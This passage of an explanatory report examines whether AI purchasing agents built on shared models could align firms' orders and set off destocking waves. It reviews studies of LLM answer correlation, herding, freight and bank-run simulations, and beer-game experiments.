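| Separate forecasts, without seeing one another | 0.0006% | 3.0 |
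| Separate forecasts, in turn, seeing earlier choices | 19.5% | 2.6 |
| One shared forecast | 30% | 3.0 |

Sharing a model doesn't make the average firm less accurate, but it makes firms err in the same quarter. Copying leads to fewer mistakes on average, because later firms learn from the first few. A shared model that was right 80% of the time would lead to even fewer, with an average of two of the ten firms wrong. But all ten would be wrong 20% of the time, slightly more often than under copying.

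The 30% figure is an upper limit for a model of this accuracy. It assumes that every copy of the model receives the same data and always gives the same answer. Copies that use their own clients' sales records would sometimes give different answers, and managers might overrule some of those answers.

Copying and shared rules also differ in how a wave of cuts would start and end.

| | Copying | Shared rule |
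|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spreads as firms learn of earlier cuts | Firms can cut in the same planning cycle |
| Do firms need to observe one another? | Yes | No |
| Response to new public information | Weak contrary evidence can stop it | Firms tend to change course together or not at all |
| Is the correlation visible beforehand? | Hardly, because it appears only once firms start to follow one another | Yes, if someone can test the software |

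Shared software can align firms' choices faster than copying can. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a freight simulation in which AI agents crowded onto the same carrier on the first day, before they could have learned from one another's choices.

Firms that copy one another in a cascade ignore their own forecasts but still have them, so a little contrary evidence makes those forecasts useful again. Firms that have replaced their own forecasts with a shared model have no other forecast to use if the model misinterprets new information. If the model interprets it correctly, all the firms may start restocking in the same week, and their suppliers would face a surge in orders after the slump.

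One advantage of shared software is that people can test it in advance. An auditor could give copies of an agent the same hypothetical news but different clients' records, then compare the orders they propose. Past orders are less informative, because a rule that reacts only to rare events has little effect on orders in calm periods. The auditor would also need to know which firms use the agent.

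### Why a better forecast can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision makers relying on the same algorithm, and shows that such reliance can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

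If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the firm that hires second would usually do better with its own evaluator. The algorithm's second choice comes from the same noisy ranking as its first, while a separate evaluation gives a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. As the algorithm improves, a firm whose rival uses it eventually becomes indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. Write U(A) or U(H) for the expected value of the first hire when that firm uses the algorithm or a human. Write U(A,H) for the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human, and so on. At the point of indifference,

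U(A) + U(A,A) = U(H) + U(A,H) < U(H) + U(H,H)

The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right side is the total when both use humans. The inequality holds because the second firm has better candidates left to choose from when the first firm chose less accurately. If the algorithm improves slightly beyond this point, each firm does better by using it regardless of what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

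The losses in the worked examples are small. In one case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower with the algorithm. Ballestero and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two AI screeners can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the screeners read different sources, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same source.

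The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm does no harm under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the harm is limited in a more general version of the hiring model. Even in the worst stable outcome, firms get at least half of the best achievable total, as long as no hire has negative value and each source of advice is more likely than not to rank two candidates correctly.

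In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further and argue that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without jobs. They accept that relying on one algorithm loses information that a diverse set would provide, but note that an "ensemble" combining many algorithms could recover it, if firms could build one in practice.

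Neither argument is very reassuring about destocking. Unlike the number of jobs, the number of orders isn't fixed, so every buyer can cut orders in the same week. An ensemble would be wrong less often, but its errors would still affect all its users at once. The hiring models also don't include a supplier who suffers when many firms err together.

Private and collective interests conflict much more sharply when the firms share a supplier. Suppose all ten buy from one that can survive losing six of their orders for a quarter, but not seven. Sales will in fact hold, so any firm that cuts its order is making a mistake. If each firm forecasts independently, without seeing what the others do, and has a 30% chance of a mistake, the chance that seven or more cut is about 1%. If they all switch to a shared model that is right 80% of the time, each firm's risk of a mistake falls to 20%, but the supplier's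 risk of failure rises from about 1% to 20%. No firm can prevent this alone. A firm that goes back to its own forecast makes more mistakes, and the supplier still fails if the other nine cut their orders.

Buying software from different vendors might not prevent the problem. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) suggests that monoculture can also arise among competing providers as a side effect of better data representations. Similarly, rival purchasing agents could reach the same forecast because they have all become good at interpreting the same public data.

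### When does it pay to buy while others cut?

When some firms cut their orders, their suppliers have spare capacity and may lower their prices, which can give competitors in the same tier of the supply chain a reason to buy. If a supplier offers 5% off and holding stock costs a firm 0.5% of the stock's value per week, the firm gains by buying goods up to ten weeks before it needs them. The gain disappears if the firm is short of cash or its own sales fall, and a buyer who expects prices to drop further may prefer to wait.

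Faster delivery makes buying more attractive, but it also means that customers need less stock. If deliveries speed up by a week, a retailer that held four weeks of stock may need only three, and lowering its target means skipping a week's order. A slump that shortens lead times can therefore lead to further cuts in orders.

Firms along a supply chain have a much stronger incentive to follow their customers' cuts. A wholesaler whose customers have halved their orders eventually has to cut its own, even if it is sure that consumers are buying as much as before. This also makes a wave in a supply chain harder to stop than an informational cascade, because a reassuring report may change the wholesaler's forecast but can't replace the orders its customers have cancelled.

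An AI agent that buys for firms in one tier would therefore serve its clients better if its copies didn't all act alike. Ballestero and colleagues show in theory that agents can easily diverge without communicating if they differ enough or can randomise reliably. Copies of the same model have no built-in differences, so they would need to act on differences between their clients, such as cash or spare warehouse space, or choose at random. At the next tier up, copies whose clients had all lost sales would have good reason to make the same cut in orders.

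### Two precedents in finance

Investors have already used similar rules at the same time, with costly results. Those who used portfolio insurance tried to limit their losses by selling as the market fell, usually selling stock-index futures. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million aims to keep at least $80 million and holds three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the difference shrinks to $14 million, so the rule allows only $42 million in shares. The fund still holds $54 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million, twice what it has just lost. As with the order-up-to rule, the response is larger than the fall that triggered it.

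On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%. A presidential task force chaired by Nicholas Brady concluded that mechanical selling by portfolio insurers and sales by a few mutual funds had contributed to the collapse. The insurers shared a type of rule and a common input, the market price, which their own sales pushed down. But share prices also fell sharply that month in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, so it can't explain the whole crash.

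In August 2007 the trouble was confined to a narrower group, quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others. A number of them suffered unprecedented losses during the week of 6 August. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", a remark that Khandani and Lo quote in their first paper on the episode.

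Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, examined the theory that many funds with similar portfolios had been selling the same holdings to reduce their borrowing. They had no record of each fund's trades, so they simulated strategies based on five common ways of valuing shares. The results suggest that funds were unwinding such portfolios from July until the end of the year, with one burst of selling between 10:45 and 11:30 am on 1 August and another from the opening of the market on 6 August until 1 pm. Khandani and Lo also simulated a strategy of rapidly buying and selling shares to provide liquidity. It lost money in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after. They take this as a sign that firms that normally provided liquidity had suddenly withdrawn their capital.

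Because the funds had similar holdings, a forced sale by one could lower prices and hurt all the others, even if they didn't use the same software or copy one another. The evidence fits this account, but it is indirect and doesn't separate the effect of similar models from that of borrowed money.

A destocking wave would differ from both episodes because firms can destock without finding a buyer. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that someone has to buy every financial asset that an investor sells, so the whole market can't sell at once. Firms destock by not reordering, and every firm in a tier can do this in the same week.

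Managers have more time to step in when firms cut inventories than when they sell shares, because inventories take weeks to run down, whereas the worst of the 2007 share selling was over within hours. Destocking also has a physical limit, since a firm with four weeks of stock can't stop buying for much longer than that without losing sales. But a fall in share prices is immediately public, while only the supplier sees a skipped order. Other firms may already have made the same cut by the time they hear about it.

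### Telling the three routes apart

Order data alone would rarely show what caused a destocking wave. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to distinguish imitation from a common reaction to news, because so many factors affect each decision. Records of which firms used which agent would help identify the cause.

If a shared rule caused the wave, clients of the same agent would cut orders within days of one another even if their finances and sales differed, while similar firms without the agent would not. In a common credit shock, the firms with the most debt falling due would cut hardest, whichever software they used. If firms were copying one another, the cuts would spread more slowly, because firms would cut only after learning of others' cuts.

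This comparison is weakened by the possibility that firms that choose the same agent were similar to begin with. A software update would provide a cleaner test. If the vendor released a new version in a week without significant news and its clients' orders all shifted, the update would be the likely cause. Investigators could also rerun the agent on the data it received at the time, leaving out one news item, to see whether it would still have cut orders.

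Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose a statistical test for financial markets. If investors rely on a shared AI signal, they should make similar errors in calm and turbulent periods, so the spread of their returns should stay about the same. If they are selling to repay debts instead, the spread should widen under stress, because some have to sell faster than others. Using US institutional holdings from 2013 to 2024, they found that the spread among investors they classed as AI-driven was 1.08 times as large under stress as in calm periods, which is not a significant difference. Among human-driven investors it was 1.41 times as large. The result is consistent with a shared signal, but Meng and Chen caution that quarterly data and the small number of crises limit the test's power.

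A version for inventories could measure how widely clients of the same agent differ in their changes in days of supply, both in ordinary quarters and in a slump. The difference between Ford and Harley-Davidson after 2008 is a rough benchmark for how much human managers vary.

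## Do copies of the same AI model make the same choices?

A shared purchasing rule aligns firms' orders only if the copies of the software applying it respond alike. This is not guaranteed with a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI model that can read information, reason in words and issue instructions. An LLM writes its answer one short piece of text at a time and usually picks each piece at random from several likely candidates, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Its temperature setting controls how often it picks the less likely candidates.

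Researchers have tested how often LLMs make the same choice when naming a city, choosing a freight carrier, trading an asset or deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. None of these experiments involved inventory, so they provide evidence about a destocking wave only by analogy.

### How often copies agree

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 LLMs and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming any city, colour or month. One group of participants only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward if their answer matched another participant's, and a third earned one if it differed. Each LLM answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

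| | Two people | Two copies of one LLM | Two different LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer will do | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In all three cases, copies of each of the 16 LLMs agreed with each other more often than people did. The LLMs did respond to the reward. When asked for a positive number, they answered "1" about 6% of the time if any number would do, and 79% of the time if they were rewarded for matching. When they were rewarded for differing, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure. That is sensible, but copies that reason alike can end up with the same obscure answer.

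When differing was rewarded, copies of the same LLM matched 26% of the time. They matched only 12% of the time when the researchers told them to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, so they were capable of differing more often than they had.

Other ways of making the copies differ helped less. Raising the temperature to its maximum reduced agreement, but people still avoided one another more successfully than the LLMs did. People also did better than LLMs given personas, each with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of a real participant. Telling an LLM that it faced an exact copy of itself cut unwanted matches by only two percentage points. Pairing different models had a much larger effect, although they still agreed more than twice as often as people when any answer would do.

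Match rates varied widely between models. When rewarded for choosing differently, copies of Google's Gemma 3 made the same choice 93% of the time and copies of DeepSeek-R1 only 11%. Ten of the 16 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Averaging the published results for each model gives a match rate of 17% for these ten and 44% for the other six. Most of the models are outdated, and copies of newer ones may be better at choosing differently when they have a reason to.

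These questions have no wrong answers, so they can show shared habits but not shared mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which shows that different LLMs' answers are highly correlated even when they are wrong. If two models made independent errors on a question with three equally tempting wrong options, they would choose the same one a third of the time. The more they exceed that rate, the less protection a firm gets from checking one vendor's forecast against another's.

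Agents may make less similar choices when their interests conflict. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied bargaining and found no evidence that negotiations through AI were more alike than negotiations between people. Ballestero and colleagues note that the buyers and sellers in that study had different roles, unlike the participants in their own experiment. Purchasing agents that negotiate with suppliers might therefore reach varied prices, even if they all decided to buy less.

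### When every agent wants the same supplier

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues is closer to purchasing. Fifty AI agents each had one load to ship every day for 30 days and chose among 20 carriers. The agents ran on commercial LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent received the carriers' prices, customer ratings, size and specialty, and ranked its top three. Its load went to the highest-ranked of the three that still had room that day. Each agent had one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, with ten agents per priority.

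On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier first, depending on which carriers were in the market. In one market, the favourite didn't change when the researchers kept the same carriers but switched to another vendor's LLM or showed the agents different information about reliability. Up to 38 agents, or 76%, chose it first. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers with a track record, so it was a reasonable choice for one shipper, but it couldn't serve all of them.

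Two kinds of feedback then spread the demand across carriers. A full carrier turned loads away, and these went to the agents' second or third choices. Carriers also adjusted their prices every day, raising them by 10% if they received requests for twice their capacity and cutting them by 5% if they received requests for half of it. In one run the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

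Across the main runs, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month their share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. As choices spread to other carriers, the average price shippers paid rose by about 80%.

The researchers slowed the price changes to a fifth of their normal speed to test whether prices or the capacity limit mattered more. On the second day, 41% of the agents still put the favourite first, compared with 23% at normal speed. But by day 30 that share was about 15% to 17% at every speed they tried. The capacity limit caused most of the spread in the agents' choices, and prices mainly determined how quickly it happened.

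Ezaki and colleagues then tested four changes to the market. They showed agents each carrier's remaining capacity that day, kept the list of carriers in a fixed order, displayed each carrier's recent popularity, or divided the shippers among the three vendors' LLMs. Showing remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. The top three carriers' final share fell from an average of 46% to 29%, and the shippers' average gain from each load, after freight costs and delays, roughly doubled. Agents could see that the favourite carrier was filling up and chose another before it turned them away.

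Mixing vendors lowered the top three's share only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With five runs for each change, the study could have missed a modest benefit. By contrast, mixing models had a large effect in the naming experiment. The results probably differ because no city or colour was the right answer, whereas prices and ratings gave every model the same reasons to prefer one carrier. Inventory decisions also rest on data, so using agents from several vendors may diversify them less than the naming experiment suggests.

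The LLMs' choices were less uniform than those of a fixed formula. When all 50 shippers ranked the full list of carriers with one scoring formula, the carriers served only 23% of the loads, compared with roughly 90% when LLMs made the choices. Results also differed by LLM vendor after the first day. Markets with Claude agents never stayed concentrated, while those with Gemini agents became the most concentrated.

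The simulation modeled which carrier shippers chose, not how much they bought. Every shipper had a load to send each day, so business that one carrier turned away could go to another. In a destocking wave, total orders fall, and no competitor gains the lost business. The capacity limit that spread shippers across carriers wouldn't prevent this, because it only lets full carriers refuse loads, and a supplier can't stop customers from skipping orders.

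### Why identical agents can still act differently

Two experiments in finance seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on herding, replacing its 32 finance professionals in London with four LLMs. The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal of good or bad news, which is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. Before seeing the signal, each trader states what it would do in either case. A trader that would buy in both cases, after most others have bought, is herding.

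In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. The LLMs did this in 61% of their decisions and the professionals in 46%. The LLMs never herded. They occasionally ignored their signals, but only to trade against the crowd.

In the other version, the price responds too slowly to earlier trades, so following the crowd can be profitable. The LLMs followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The LLMs never herded, although herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of cases.

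The LLMs' reluctance to herd came partly from failing to use the evidence in earlier trades. In an example from the updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at 62. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, as if nobody had traded yet. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought in either case. After the researchers told the LLMs when herding would be profitable, the LLMs herded in 47% of their decisions. Firms that adjust their agents to maximise profit could similarly remove some of the reluctance to herd.

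Nor does a low rate of herding mean that copies act independently. In the version with slow prices, three of the four LLMs followed their signals in every decision. Copies of these models had exactly the same rule, and their trades differed only because their signals did. Two copies with independent signals would make the same trade

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. If both received the same signal, they would make the same trade every time. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this kind of monoculture to other research.

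One of their variations shows how a habit shared by copies of a model can lead them all to make the same mistake. They made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual meanings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, although its instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not affected. A purchasing agent could likewise misread an unusual economic report in the same way for all its clients, and an upgrade might fix the problem for all of them.

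The other experiment found disagreement even among copies with identical information. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a run on a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw their money early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. One who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments and W is the number of investors who withdraw. Each withdrawal hurts those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay for it.

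With θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws, 1 if 20 investors do and 0.79 if 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if most others will stay, and withdraw if most others will withdraw. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is best when θ is below 0.5 and staying is best when θ is above about 0.77.

The researchers gave 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1 the same instructions and set the temperature to zero. The copies all made the same choice when one was clearly best, but they often split in the range between 0.5 and 0.77. Their written reasoning shows that nearly all of them correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to stay, while others expected a run, assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make the copies reason differently.

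When each investor instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the copies no longer disagreed about what the others would do. In one such case, all 30 copies reasoned that investors would withdraw if their readings fell below a certain cutoff. Sixteen had readings below it and withdrew, while 14 had readings above it and stayed. As in the trading experiment, the copies applied the same rule to different information.

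Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simpler kind of AI that learns the value of each action by trial and error. After 500,000 practice rounds, all the Q-learning investors withdrew when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was above.

The Q-learning investors became too cautious when the researchers changed the payoffs so that the fund could fail completely and pay nothing to those who stayed. After a few such losses, they learned to withdraw, and then had little chance to discover that staying usually paid. They kept withdrawing even at values of θ where staying was better on average whatever the others did. The LLMs calculated the average payoff and hardly changed their behaviour. Purchasing software that learns from results could develop a similar bias after a few expensive surpluses and hold too little stock. If many clients shared what the software had learned, they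 would share the bias too.

### Evidence from real trading

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from AI service outages. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks popular with private investors, the study compares trading during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

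Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages, which suggests that some of them relied on ChatGPT. Stocks also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Measures of disagreement among investors rose. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5%, more than twice the fall in company-specific volatility.

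In He's interpretation, ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so errors that would have cancelled out move the whole market instead. When ChatGPT was available, prices also tended to fall briefly and then recover after heavy selling by private investors. This suggests that the sellers had overreacted rather than acted on information the market had missed.

The timing of the outages makes it plausible that ChatGPT was the cause, but the study had no data on which investors used it or what they asked. The most direct sign of investors taking the same side would be a larger gap between their purchases and sales when ChatGPT was available, but that gap didn't change significantly. Fewer trades could also explain some of the fall in common movements. But investors may have switched to other AI services during the outages, which would make the measured effect too small.

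A second study covers cryptocurrency trading. Ballestero and colleagues cite *When AI Fails* (2026), a natural experiment by Cao, Wang and Yang, as field evidence that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture in that market. Both studies concern financial trading, where people can act on an AI's advice much faster than a purchasing department would.

### From matching answers to matching cuts

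A retailer's best inventory target depends mainly on its own sales, costs and delivery times, and much less on what other retailers do. The identical copies acting as fund investors disagreed because each had to guess what the others would do. Agents that set inventory targets would have less reason to guess, so they might agree more often than the investors did. In the naming experiment, the closest case offered no reward for matching or differing, and copies gave the same answer 58% of the time. That figure doesn't predict how often purchasing agents would agree, because an agent with sales data has much more information to base its choice on than one asked to name a city.

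Copies would agree less if firms gave them different instructions. In the freight simulation, all 50 shippers used the same template and differed only in their stated priorities. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the first-day crowding as an upper bound and describe their shippers as closer to copies of one centrally designed agent than to systems built by different firms. Even small changes in wording can reduce agreement. When Ballestero and colleagues told LLMs to think thoroughly before giving any valid answer, copies matched 45% of the time instead of 57%. Firms that bought a finished product from one vendor would probably share much of their instructions, unlike firms that built their own agents on the same LLM.

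Private data would also make agents' decisions differ, as separate signals did in the trading and fund experiments. He's study contains a hint of this, since the overreaction linked to ChatGPT was weaker for companies with more recent news. But private data may offer the least protection in a downturn, when firms need it most. Some clients' sales rise while others' fall in a quiet month, but most fall together in a downturn, so their agents would be applying the same rule to increasingly similar records.

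Differences in stock levels protect suppliers less than one might expect. Suppose an agent serves four firms that each sell 100 units a week but start from different inventory positions, and it lowers each firm's inventory target from 400 units to 300.

| Position before ordering | Order under the old target | Order under the new target | Cut in this week's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
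| 250 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 360 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The firms' orders look different, but three have cut by the same amount. The fourth can't order less than zero, so it cuts by 40 units now and by the other 60 the following week. Stock levels would make a real difference only if the agent considered them when setting the target, for example by leaving the target unchanged at firms already short of goods.

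Randomness in the agents' answers wouldn't prevent a wave either. Imagine 1,000 firms whose agents each have a 5% chance of cutting the inventory target in a normal week and a 60% chance after a piece of bad news. If the agents decide independently after the news, any two of them will make the same choice only

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time, about as often as two coin tosses match. Yet about 600 firms will cut in the same week instead of the usual 50. Random choices are useful when agents need to spread out among carriers, because each agent can go somewhere different. When the news makes every agent more likely to cut, randomness changes which firms cut but hardly affects how many do.

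## How do AI agents order stock in a simulated supply chain?

If news leads many purchasing agents to cut their orders, the size of the resulting wave depends on how much each agent orders afterwards and whether the agents make the same mistakes. Researchers have started to measure both by having LLMs play the beer game and similar simulations, in which each agent runs one company.

### LLMs in all four roles

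In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every agent read its stock, its backlog, the incoming order, its last order and its last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. As in the classroom game, only the retailer saw what consumers bought. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each setup.

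The researchers compared the agents with 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, totaling more than 100 people. They excluded one team, whose costs reached $208,920. The other eleven teams had average costs of $3,207 over 20 weeks. The table shows the LLMs' average costs over the same period.

| | No help | With a budget cap | With current consumer demand | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | not reported |
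| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,063 |
| Qwen | $728 | $708 | $678 | $652 |

The best LLM set-up cost $652, which is 80% below the students' average. But a few very expensive games raised that average, and the set-up's cost was 62% below the median team's $1,735. GPT-5 mini without help cost a third less than the student average, yet seven of the eleven teams did better. Only Qwen was clearly better than most students, but it is unclear which version was used, because Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and list the older Qwen2.5 3B in their detailed cost table.

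The choice of model mattered most. Simulated supply chains run by GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason through a problem before answering, had more than twice the costs of those run by students. Two other models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

The budget cap gave each agent a fixed sum to spend. This prevented an agent that ran out of stock from placing an enormous order, but it couldn't prevent an agent from ordering too little. The cap cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which rarely needed it in a 20-week game.

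Telling every agent what consumers had bought that week lowered costs for all four models, but sharing more data had mixed results. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility sharply cut GPT-4o mini's costs, to $2,171. More advanced models did worse with this extra material than with the current week's figure alone. Information about stock and goods on order, which usually helps people, often made the agents' order swings larger.

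The wording of the instructions also affected costs. When the researchers told agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%, but GPT-5 mini's rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%. The researchers nevertheless describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. A vendor that reworded its instructions could therefore change all its clients' orders in the same week, and might not know in advance whether the change would help.

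### Why the same game ends differently

Costs differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week version, in which small differences have more time to grow. The last column shows the standard deviation of costs as a share of the average.

| | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
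| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Student teams varied even more. In the 20-week game, the standard deviation across the eleven teams was 93% of their average, compared with 13% to 46% across games played by the same LLM. But different students played each game, whereas the LLM had the same demand and instructions every time. A firm would expect purchasing software to place similar orders under the same conditions.

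The differences between games were also larger further up the chain. In a given week, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in all 30 Qwen games, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. The differences also grew over time at each company. If the wholesaler orders a few more cases in one game than in another, it has a different amount of stock the next week, which affects its next order. The distributor receives a different order, so its decisions start to diverge too.

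Long and colleagues call this growth the agent bullwhip. It occurs when the variance of a tier's order in a given week, measured across repeated games with the same demand, rises from one tier to the next or from one week to the next. The ordinary bullwhip effect instead concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game.

Order variance has two parts. One comes from demand, the other from the agent's own decisions:

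Var(q) = Var(average order for each demand path) + average of Var(q for a given demand path)

Suppose demand is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an agent orders 80 units on average when it is weak and 120 when it is strong. At either level of demand, its orders vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 30. The total variance of its orders is 1,300, of which 20² = 400 comes from demand and 30² = 900 from the agent's decisions. Perfectly steady demand would remove only 400 of the 1,300.

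To isolate the effect of the agents' decisions, the researchers fixed consumer demand at four cases a week. Orders still varied from game to game, and they varied more upstream and in later weeks.

A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Each tier in the model follows an order-up-to rule, but its target contains a random error with variance σ². A target that is one unit too high makes the agent order one unit too many, and then one too few the next week when the error disappears. Each error therefore affects two orders, and the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ². Each later tier adds errors of its own and amplifies those it receives. The decision part at tier k is at least

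2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of sales in the target, and λ is the forecast's weight on the latest order. With three weeks of sales and a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The variance then rises at least 28-fold, from 2σ² at the retailer to at least 56σ² at the factory. The model allows negative orders and treats the errors at different tiers as independent. It explains why small errors can grow, but it doesn't predict how large they will be in practice.

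### Voting and further training

Long and colleagues tried a common method for making an LLM more consistent, which is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. They collected 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but results still differed substantially between games, and extreme orders remained. Demand and instructions were identical, so the differences must have started with random variation in the model's answers that voting did not remove. The researchers conclude that the model lacks a stable way of managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods already on order, and asking it more often repeats the same faulty reasoning.

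Changing the model itself worked better. The researchers trained Qwen further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They had it play many games with random demand, scored each order by the costs that followed for the company that placed it, and compared that score with scores from the same week of other games. The training made the model more likely to place orders that scored better than average and less likely to place the rest. They trained one shared model on the experience of all four companies, then had a separate copy run each company using only local information.

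After this training, the average cost in the standard game fell by 40% and the highest cost in 30 games fell by more than half. No order exceeded 100 cases. A budget cap was easier to apply and reduced variation by about as much as training did. Using both helped little more than using either alone.

Models trained separately for each company, using only that company's results, performed worse than the untrained model and still placed extreme orders. This matters in practice because suppliers and customers are separate firms that rarely share their costs. A vendor serving firms at several tiers might have enough data to train one shared model, if its clients allowed it.

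### What would cancel out across many firms?

No experiment has tested how such errors add up across an industry, so the answer has to be inferred. Thirty games with the same agent and the same demand resemble 30 separate supply chains whose firms all bought the same software. Adding up the orders from all 30 chains would largely cancel the differences between games and leave the behavior common to all of them.

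Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this in a formula. If N agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Independent errors tend to cancel out as the number of agents grows, but shared errors don't. Suppose 1,000 firms each order about 100 units a week, with a standard deviation of 30. If their errors are independent, the total of 100,000 units has a standard deviation of about 950, or less than 1%. A correlation of just 0.1 raises this to about 9,500. Ross and colleagues tested seven LLMs on trading decisions and found that the shared part made up about half of the variance that price gaps didn't explain. They leave open whether this would hold outside finance.

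A shared habit can make firms cut orders too far even without randomness. The firm in the earlier example wanted to shed 100 units, but because it ignored goods on order, it cut its orders by 150 before the first smaller delivery arrived. If 1,000 firms had the same habit and lowered their targets together, their suppliers would lose orders for 150,000 units instead of 100,000. Adding more firms would only increase the loss.

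Agent bullwhip is therefore mainly a danger to individual firms and to suppliers with few customers. An industry-wide wave would depend more on how the agents behave on average. Further training could make their orders more alike, because it removes much of the randomness that makes one copy differ from another. This would help suppliers if the trained model had learned to respond correctly to a slump, but if it had learned to cut orders too deeply, nearly every client would do so.

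### Do LLMs forget what they have ordered?

Like human players, LLMs could fail to account properly for goods on order, even when the software displays the figure.

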